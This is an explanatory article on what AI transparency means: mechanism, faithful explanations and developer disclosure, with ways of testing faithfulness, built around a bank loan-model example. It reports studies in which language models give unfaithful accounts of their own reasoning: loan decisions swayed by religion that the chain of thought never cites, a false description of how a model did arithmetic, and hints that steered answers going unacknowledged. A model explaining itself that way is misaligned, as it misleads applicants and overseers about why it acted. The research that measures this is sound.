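# Defining the transparency of AI models: faithful explanations, documentation and training disclosure

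## What it can mean to call an AI model transparent

Transparency is a general term for how open an AI model is to understanding or inspection. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. The word's meaning is less settled. People use it for three properties, any of which a model can have without the others: people can follow how the model works, the explanations that accompany its answers are true, and the organisation that made it has published information about it.

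Suppose a bank uses a language model to help decide on loans. The model processes a woman's application and writes a short assessment recommending refusal, and a loan officer follows the recommendation. Different people might then ask to see different things. An engineer may want to see the calculation that turned the application into the recommendation. The applicant probably wants to know the true reason for her refusal. The bank's risk officer would rather have a document on the model's limits, for example on whether anyone tested it on self-employed applicants. A regulator may ask what data the model learned from, and whether the data included decades of old loan decisions with whatever prejudice those contained. The bank could fully meet any one of these requests without meeting the other three.

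Some requests for transparency have a legal basis. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act set rules on communicating the reasons for certain credit decisions.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the model's outputs fit a body of examples, the training data. A language model is trained on text, and its basic operation is to estimate how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. It produces sentences by repeating this step. By 2023, large models had hundreds of billions of weights, and some had more than a trillion,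 according to *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023).

The developer of a model is the organisation that trains and releases it. In the loan case, this is probably not the bank. A software supplier may have fine-tuned a developer's general-purpose model, which means training it further on specialised data such as old loan files, and the bank may have added its own written instructions. Liao and Wortman Vaughan therefore separate the base model, the adapted model and the application that contains it. The distinction matters because a developer might publish a good deal about the base model while nobody outside the supplier knows which loan files were used for fine-tuning.

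An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. It can come from a separate method, such as one that scores how far each item in the application pushed the result up or down. If it comes from the language model itself, it is called a self-explanation. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Self-explanations and chains of thought may read like the reason for the refusal, but the model produces them token by token, like all its output, and neither is a log of the calculation.

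### A mechanism that a person can follow

The oldest of the three kinds of definition concerns the model's mechanism. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) writes that transparency connotes "understanding the mechanism by which the model works", and he distinguishes three levels of that understanding.

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person could take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. (Researchers who test explanations use the same word for how well an observer can predict a model's answers with an explanation's help, which is a different matter.)
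- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. One can prove, for instance, that training will settle on a single solution.

Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models by logistic regression and cited interpretability as a motive. Logistic regression multiplies each item (debt ratio, number of late payments) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With a dozen items, a loan officer could do this on a calculator, each weight can be interpreted, and the mathematics of training is well understood. But a logistic regression can be transparent at one level and not at another. With many thousands of inputs, nobody could do the sum by hand, and heavily processed inputs leave the weights without a clear meaning. Interpretations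 of the weights are also fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information on age. Lipton therefore rejects the general claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A compact network may be easier to work through than an unwieldy list of rules.

The bank's language model is too large to pass the test of simulatability. Whether it is decomposable is less clear, because mechanistic interpretability research has had only partial success in identifying what individual components of a network do. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines transparency more strictly. It requires the model's internal logic to be "fully visible and comprehensible", so that an observer can trace the entire path to a decision for any input. A developer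 that publishes the weights satisfies only the visibility condition. The glossary also treats opacity as relative to the observer, so a model may be a black box to a loan officer but not to the engineer who built it.

Transparency, then, is a property of a mechanism in relation to some reader. A claim that a model is transparent is false if a competent reader who has the weights and the input still cannot trace the output, or can trace the arithmetic but cannot give the parts any meaning. Which of these failures counts depends on the level in question, so Lipton wants every such claim to fix a specific definition first. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, as summarised in *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), also distinguishes between knowing the algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code realises it, and knowing what happened when the program ran on one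 occasion. The applicant is mostly interested in the single run that ended in her refusal.

The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's three terms but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the finished model, not its training. Policy writers use the phrase even more broadly. Larsson and Heintz describe a report on algorithmic transparency that lists seven matters to address. One concerns algorithms, and the rest concern such things as data, goals and compliance.

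### Explanations that match the model's reasoning

The applicant needs the explanation of her refusal to be true of the process behind it, but she does not need to understand the whole model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately represents the reasoning that produced the output. It is usually contrasted with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. Faithfulness is a property of individual explanations, so the same model could give a faithful reason to one applicant and an unfaithful one to the next.

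*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a faithful self-explanation as one that mentions the true causal factors behind the decision. To test whether an explanation is faithful, someone can change one item in the application, which creates a counterfactual input, and run the model again. If the recommendation flips but the explanation didn't mention that item, the explanation omitted something that mattered. If the explanation cited the item but changing it makes no difference, the explanation wrongly presented it as a factor.

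Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran an experiment very close to the loan case. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and compared versions of each application that differed in one attribute. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, a sentence about religious affiliation shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants from minority religions. In one pair with identical finances, the model approved one version and rejected the other. Its chain of thought described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval, and cited religion in neither. Across all the decisions that flipped, the chain of thought cited religion in 12.4% of responses.

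The team took one response per version, so any single flip could be chance. The statistics support a tendency across the 2,500 applications, but not a conclusion about any one refusal. The team was also lenient towards the models in judging whether they had cited a factor, and counted a chain of thought as citing religion even if it mentioned religion only to dismiss it. The other six models cited religion by that standard, so the team set it aside for them.

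An explanation can name the right factors and still misstate their effects. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system, scored how far each item had pushed a prediction up or down, and passed the four most influential items to a small language model that wrote the rationale. In a case they audited, the rationale described three of the four items as raising the risk when, according to their scores, they lowered it. A test that checked only whether the items were mentioned would have passed this rationale, although an applicant who relied on it would have changed the wrong things. This is one documented case, and the scores were an uncertain standard because the two scoring methods agreed fairly well on which items mattered but poorly on their order. Pratama and Tseng consider a fluent but ungrounded rationale more dangerous than a clumsy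 one because readers find it more persuasive.

Afroogh and colleagues object to explaining a black box with a simpler second model. They argue that if the second model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining, so any such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is stronger against a stand-in for the entire model than against the explanation the applicant requested, because a statement that her debt ratio decided the matter could be accurate about one refusal without explaining most of the model.

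### Disclosure by the developer

The risk officer and the regulator, by contrast, want an organisation to disclose what it knows. ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) takes this view, defining transparency as the property of a system "that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system", such as its features, limitations, data and design choices. It sorts that information into context, system, model and dataset levels. Much of the information is documentation, a structured written account such as a model card. Training disclosure is information about, or access to, the data and procedure used to produce the model's weights.

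The standard's wording makes transparency a property of the system, but the developer's conduct brings it about. On this view, two identical copies of a model could differ in transparency if one company published its records and the other withheld them. The claim that a model is transparent is false if the developer withholds relevant information, publishes something untrue, or publishes the information where the people concerned never receive it. The claim can still be true when nobody can say why the model refused a given applicant, because a developer may disclose everything it knows and not know that. A model can also be easy to understand without being transparent in this sense, as when a lender publishes a short scoring formula that anyone can work through by hand but keeps secret the customer records from which it derived the weights.

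Transparency also requires that information reach the people it is meant for, and this is arguably where current practice is weakest. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. The groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. These figures measure satisfaction with disclosure more than its quality, and the policymakers were recruited mostly through the researchers' own networks.

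### Definitions that combine the three

Official texts usually use "transparency" in more than one sense. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) says in its rationale for *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that the term "carries multiple meanings". These include disclosing that AI is in use, enabling people to understand how a system "is developed, trained, operates, and deployed", and explaining outcomes so that people can challenge them, including, where feasible, the factors and logic that led to a decision. The OECD does not generally extend transparency to source code or proprietary datasets, so a bank could satisfy much of the principle with a model whose mechanism nobody outside the developer has seen. The request for factors that "led to" a decision presupposes a faithful explanation, but the stated criteria are that the information be plain,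 meaningful and easy to understand, and a plausible but false explanation can meet all of them.

Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, used 24 criteria to compare what seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act, mean by transparency. At least two team members read each document. All seven documents connect transparency with training data, six connect it with explanations of particular outputs, and only three clearly extend it to a model's learned weights. Three offer no clear definition of the term, and no two have fully compatible conceptions of it. The sample was small and mainly European, but this does not affect the team's more general observation that telling users they are dealing with AI, explaining outputs to auditors and giving access to training data are separate measures an organisation can take.

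Scholars also mix the families. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes transparency in language-model systems in terms of disclosed parameters and observable features such as token probabilities, with documentation as a further option. Smith and colleagues list model cards among the tools of explainability, although a model card describes a model in general and does not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

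A more deliberate attempt to hold the field together is that of Liao and Wortman Vaughan. They acknowledge that no agreed definition exists and start from a purpose, which is to let the people concerned form an appropriate understanding of a model. Four approaches serve it:

- model reporting, meaning documentation of what a model is for and how the developer built it;
- publishing the results of evaluations;
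- providing explanations, whether by exposing the inner workings or by approximating them afterwards;
- communicating uncertainty, for example with a probability that an answer is correct.

In this scheme, reporting and evaluations mostly support functional understanding, of what the model can do, while explanations aim at mechanistic understanding, of how it does it. The scheme is useful because it puts a person's goal first. Someone who generates poems for fun needs little of this information, while a refused loan applicant needs a good deal. But the scheme has no common test for transparency. A model report fails if it is incomplete or wrong, an explanation fails if it misstates the model's reasoning, and a statement of uncertainty fails if answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. The last of these is a failure of calibration, which belongs to none of the three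 families. A credit assessment could include well-calibrated odds that the applicant will repay and a false reason for them.

Brännström and colleagues go further and define transparency relative to a person. They call a system transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can settle the questions that person legitimately has in her role. This explains why the bank's risk officer may be satisfied while the applicant is not. The definition also covers more than the model, since "why did you refuse me?" is partly a question about the loan officer and the bank's rules. They deliberately leave aside whether the person can understand the answer, though Liao and Wortman Vaughan regard such understanding as the purpose of transparency.

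### The other meaning of faithfulness

In research on text generation, "faithfulness" has a second, older meaning. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it as staying consistent with and truthful to the source the model received. *Averaging Bias* (2026) still uses the word this way when it instructs a judge model (a language model that grades text) to count a summary sentence as faithful only if the source document supports every factual claim in it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from the faithfulness of reasoning, which is whether an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction.

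An explanation can be faithful to how a model reached its output but unfaithful to the model's input. Suppose the bank's model writes that it recommends refusal because of two missed payments, but the applicant's file shows none. That statement is unfaithful to the file. If the model misread the file and recommended refusal because of the misreading, the statement is still a faithful explanation, and it is useful because the applicant can see exactly what to contest.

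## Faithfulness: an explanation that matches the model's reasoning

A faithful explanation is usually defined as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", where "prediction" means any output, including a loan recommendation. This definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about natural language processing (NLP). The idea was not new, and other researchers used words such as "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" for much the same quality. But many of them never said which quality of an explanation they were testing, and no consistent formal definition existed. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is also informal. It doesn't specify what a model's reasoning process is, which has caused much of the later disagreement.

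### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint is that researchers confuse faithfulness with plausibility. For instance, some systems train a separate component to imitate explanations that people wrote. This training encourages text that sounds like a human reason, but it does not guarantee that the text reflects how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned, and this belief has legal consequences. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the model relied on the defendant's postcode. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst possible outcome here.

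Their other, deliberately extreme example is a false explanation that helps people. An imaginary system explains a model's answers with a heat map, which colours each word of the input by how much it supposedly mattered. The system colours random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the coloured content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But the maps only show whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by users are no evidence of faithfulness. More contentiously, they would also exclude human judgement from faithfulness evaluation altogether.

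*ICE* (2026) tested three language models on a task with human-written explanations and found almost no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value) between how well an explanation agreed with the human ones and how faithful it was. The faithfulness score is only an indirect measure, so the result could partly be due to the score measuring faithfulness poorly.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

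Nobody can look up a model's reasoning process and compare it with an explanation. Researchers therefore test for properties that they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg went through these tests and found three assumptions beneath them, mostly unstated:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of two models that always agree. It also follows that an explanation which can itself make decisions, such as a list of rules, is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's.
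- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two similar refusals of similar applicants in different ways.
- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest. If so, a heat map can be faithful, and researchers can check it by deleting the words it marks as important.

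Jacovi and Goldberg report these as the field's working assumptions and do not vouch for them. All three have trouble with fairly simple cases.

The model assumption is unreliable when there is more than one way to get an answer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, but they used 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, but then seemed to add them in two different ways. Some used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average falls into.

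Clock and Pizza networks differ in the scores they give to each candidate answer *c* for a sum *a* + *b*. For a Clock network, the score is roughly cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is a constant that fixes the spacing of the numbers on the circle. For a Pizza network, the same expression is multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. This factor is close to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. If they are right, two networks can produce the same sums by different reasoning, and a method that explained both identically would be wrong about at least one, even though the identical explanations would count in the method's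 favour under the model assumption.

Later work disputes the example. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of the same trained networks and studied whole groups of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. Both networks arranged their inputs in the same disc, and the pattern that supposedly marked a Pizza network also appeared in the Clock network. They concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports a common algorithm, but with low-level differences between the networks. So whether two models "use the same reasoning process" may depend on the level of detail at which one compares them, which the definition of faithfulness does not specify.

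More troublingly, a model can give an unfaithful explanation of its own reasoning. In a study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel pathway found the last digit from something like a memorised table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it gives the right answer to every sum. The explanation would therefore pass a test that only compared the method's answers with the model's, wherever the model adds correctly.

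The tracing method shows only part of the computation, so something like carrying could still happen elsewhere in the model. But the researchers also tested the pathway by intervening on it. In a different text where the model had to complete a date, they replaced the internal feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

The prediction assumption fails for models with thresholds. A lender's model might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and then refuse any remaining applicant with two missed payments. Two applicants have nearly identical files with two missed payments each, but one has debts of 41% of income and the other 39%. The model refuses the first because of her debts and the second because of her missed payments. A faithful method has to explain these refusals differently, but under the prediction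 assumption, that difference would count as a fault. If neither applicant had missed any payments, the model would refuse the first and accept the second, although it compared both applicants' debts with the same 40% limit.

Neural networks may quite often produce the same output through different reasoning. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that a classifier reduces a complicated calculation to one of a few labels, so an unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning is unchanged. Inputs that look alike to people can lead to very different calculations, which is why tiny, deliberately chosen changes can fool a network. If the explanation changes between two such inputs, the explanation method may be unreliable, or it may have correctly detected a change in the model's reasoning.

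The linearity assumption fails when reasons interact. A common way to score an input is to subtract the model's output without it from the output with it. Suppose a model gives a refusal score of 1 if an applicant has either a high debt ratio or missed payments, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so each gets an importance of 1 − 1 = 0, and the heat map is blank. If the model instead refuses only applicants who have both problems, removing either one lowers the score to 0, so each gets an importance of 1, and the contributions add up to twice the output. Such interactions are common in language. For example, the effect of "good" in a review depends on whether "not" precedes it.

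Deletion causes a further problem because most models never saw inputs with pieces missing during training, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A model's response to a deletion may therefore show how it handles unfamiliar inputs and reveal little about the missing word's effect.

### The dispute over attention weights

Two of these assumptions conflicted in a 2019 debate about attention. Attention is a part of a neural network that gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the words' internal representations. Researchers often presented heat maps of these weights as explanations.

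Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. In one negative film review, a model gave a high weight to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and shifted the attention to other words, notably "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both have been responsible. They also found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance. On long film reviews, the average rank correlation with one such measure was about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a much simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace did not regard the other measures as a ground truth, and they allowed that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

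Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns its attention weights along with everything else, so weights that someone substitutes for a single review do not belong to any trained model. A real alternative, they argued, would be a complete second model trained to make the same predictions with different attention across a whole dataset. They trained such models, though the attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's substitutes did. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights but only 0.700 with the second model's weights, which was worse than giving every word the same weight. On one medical dataset, the second model's weights did just as well as the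 originals.

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, under which two different heat maps for one prediction are enough to discredit the method. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, under which discrediting it takes two whole models. Neither approach settles whether attention is faithful. A rival model that makes the same predictions with different attention is evidence against attention only if models with the same predictions also reason the same way. If the rival reasons differently, both heat maps could be accurate. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction should be cautious.

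### Degrees of faithfulness

By 2020, researchers were mostly using the assumptions to show that methods were not faithful. They looked for an input on which a method broke one of the assumptions, and they usually found one. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that the two will differ on some inputs if enough are tested. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful method a "unicorn", because every method will eventually fail a yes-or-no standard.

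This argument applies to methods, which have to work across many inputs. A single explanation, such as "your debts exceed 40% of your income" in the threshold example, can still be exactly right. Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative is to grade faithfulness by model and task, since a method might be reliable for film reviews but not for answering questions. They would also grade it by region of the input space, meaning a group of similar inputs or even a single one. They want researchers to be able to say that a method is faithful enough for a particular use, but they left it to the field to develop a scale.

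Later results suggest that grading by model and task is necessary. In one set of tests, *ICE* scored attention-based explanations on a scale where anything below 50% counts as anti-faithful, or actively misleading. For the language model GPT-2, the explanations scored 60.6% on short sentences from film reviews but 44.0% on full-length reviews. For a version of Llama 3.2, a newer model, they scored higher on the full reviews (71.3%) than on the sentences (53.2%). On these numbers, the faithfulness of attention varies with the model and the text, even when the task is always judging opinions about films.

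In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) complain that Jacovi and Goldberg left the practical details unspecified, and propose a graded score. It measures how much a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer, here another language model, predict its answers to similar questions. Across 18 models, the explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in prediction. But 5–15% of them were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. The results also varied across inputs. In an income prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two questions differed in the person's level of education, while a difference in sex, race or age had almost no effect.

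Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models to be interpretable from the start, define faithfulness more formally. Their definition is relative to a model, a set of interventions (such as masking a word) and a tolerance. The explanation must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. This again gives a yes-or-no verdict, but only for a stated purpose and margin of error.

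Madsen and colleagues also distinguish two ways an explanation can be wrong. Suppose a model has an internal variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. An explanation could be exactly right about how much this variable affected the output, which they call causal faithfulness, but lack semantic faithfulness because it misleads readers about what the variable represents. A claim that a model is interpretable by design needs checking for both kinds of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against accepting such claims without checking them.

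### Whether the assumptions survive language models

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote mainly about models that choose from a fixed set of labels. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that none of the three assumptions holds for large language models that explain themselves. Their paper is also an opinion piece and reports no new experiments.

They first object that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Developers usually let a model choose among likely tokens partly at random, so two runs on identical input can end in different answers with different self-explanations. Taken literally, the model assumption then implies that a model does not share a reasoning process with itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend, in general terms, not treating a single run as conclusive. A tester could instead compare how often each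 answer occurs over many runs. This works less well if the model writes a chain of thought first, because the text may steer the answer. Two runs may then involve different reasoning, and an explanation of one might not be true of the other.

Language models are also sensitive to wording. Removing a comma can change the answer, so inputs that seem similar to a person may not be similar for the model. This weakens the prediction assumption. Asking for an explanation can also affect performance, so a bank that asks its model to justify a recommendation may get a different recommendation than it would have otherwise.

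Finally, the linearity assumption is weakened because a model may disregard the input and answer from what it learned in training. Models still label the sentiment of a text after researchers delete every word that expresses sentiment, and they answer questions that lack the necessary information. But this is not clearly a defect of deletion tests. If a model attributes its verdict to the word "dreadful" and gives the same verdict without it, the model may have had a second sufficient reason, as the blank heat map showed, or the test may have caught a false explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues concede. Their stronger point is that altered text may be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or may contain patterns that the model can exploit.

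These objections count against the tests more than the definition. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves define faithfulness in nearly the same words as Jacovi and Goldberg, and a test can mislead about faithfulness only if faithfulness is distinct from the test's result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly argues that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

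A more serious problem for the definition is that there may be no single reasoning process to match. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms fitted the same network equally well by the field's own criteria. If this is also true of large models, "the model's reasoning" is ambiguous unless the definition specifies what kind of account an explanation should give. In the addition example, the model was right that the 6 and the 9 determined the last digit, so its explanation would be faithful as an account of which inputs mattered, but not as an account of the steps the model took.

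Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful, arguing that a language model has no access to the processes that generate its output. Mayne and colleagues' results count against the strong form of this claim. A model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but it does not show that they know how they work inside. The schoolbook account of addition, for example, would predict a model's sums very well even if the model added differently.

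### Actionability

Given the state of the tests, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also evaluate actionability, which is how far an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. They see three uses for self-explanations. A language model could translate the output of technical explanation methods into ordinary language, set out arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh, or present several points of view to a group that has to deliberate. To evaluate the second use, they suggest experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without the explanations.

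They insist that actionability complements faithfulness and does not replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is clearly right for a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change. It is less clear for some of the uses that Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend. A loan officer who reads the model's text as an argument can check it against the file, and the argument may be sound even if it did not influence the model's recommendation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this when they value such arguments for raising assumptions and alternatives rather than for revealing anything about the model.

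The proposed experiments could not distinguish these cases. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map, which highlights random words and punctuation marks, would do well in a comparison of users' accuracy with and without explanations, but an applicant would learn nothing from it about what to change in her file.

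## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers usually cannot observe a model's reasoning, so they commonly change its input and observe the effect on its answer, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes. They first have to decide what a faithful explanation would imply about the outcome, and that decision serves as a working definition of faithfulness. Researchers use at least four such definitions. An explanation may count as faithful if the model needs the words it cites, if it mentions factors that demonstrably changed the answer, if the answer depends on the explanation, or if it helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

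### Removing the words an explanation cites

Some explanations consist of words picked out from the input, which researchers call a rationale. For a refused loan application, the rationale might be "two missed payments". If the refusal depended on these words, removing them should lower the model's confidence in refusing, and the model should still refuse when given only those words.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, turned these two expectations into scores. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then:

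- comprehensiveness = *p*(whole input) − *p*(input without the rationale)
- sufficiency = *p*(whole input) − *p*(rationale alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, somewhat confusingly, low sufficiency. Suppose the model gives refusal a probability of 0.90 on the full application, 0.30 without the missed payments and 0.85 on the missed payments alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85), both good results.

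Many explanation methods give every word a score instead of selecting a few. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the effects. Because a model may react to any deletion, they also ranked words at random for comparison. On film reviews, the random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.058. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, scored 0.187. Attention weights scored 0.129, although they matched the passages that people had marked as evidence more closely than LIME did. On pairs of short sentences, attention weights had a worse sufficiency score than the random ranking (0.583 compared with 0.487, where lower is better).

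A rationale containing the entire application would do very well on both scores, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of similar length. Backup reasons, which left the heat map blank in an earlier example, are harder to deal with. If high debts and missed payments would each be enough for refusal and an applicant has both, a rationale that cites only her debts scores zero on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Together, the scores correctly show that the debts were sufficient but not necessary, but they don't show which of the two reasons the model used.

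The model's output on a fragment may also have little to do with the rationale. On a reading comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, meaning the model was more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the full text.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these scores to systems in which one component selects some words and a second sees only those words. They regard such systems as faithful by construction. This is true of the second component, but the design does not show why the first component selected those words.

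Erasure also works for only a narrow range of explanations. If the explanation is a sentence such as "your income is too unstable for a loan of this size", there may be no particular words in the application to remove.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers can test a free-text explanation by adding something to the input that they expect to influence the model. They check that it did, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

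Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach for chains of thought in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the right option followed a pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the method to six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, which Young reused with more explicit wording:

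- a Stanford professor believes the answer is C;
- the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation;
- the options are in a new order, so that the hinted one always comes first;
- a tag in the question's metadata gives C as the answer;
- the automated grading system expects C;
- someone has obtained the answer, C, through unauthorised access to the answer key.

In Young's version, a model first answers the question without a hint. It then answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. Young counts the hint as influential only if the answer changes, and changes to the hinted option. A judge model then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint. The score is:

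faithfulness rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced responses

Chen and colleagues reported faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 responses it influenced. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Faithfulness rates from hint tests therefore depend heavily on the choice of hints and on what counts as acknowledging them, and rates from different studies are not comparable.

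Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. When a hint influenced their answer, they acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases for the unauthorised answer key and 77.7% for the grading system, but in only 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for their own supposed earlier answer. The models therefore disclosed apparent cheating more often than social pressure, which is mildly reassuring. However, the answer key hint explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have made it harder to leave out. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

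Test results also depend on which text one treats as the explanation. A rougher keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked for one option, so the final answers may simply have left out reasoning already given in the chain of thought. Whatever the cause, an applicant who receives only the final answer could learn much less than an auditor who reads the chain of thought.

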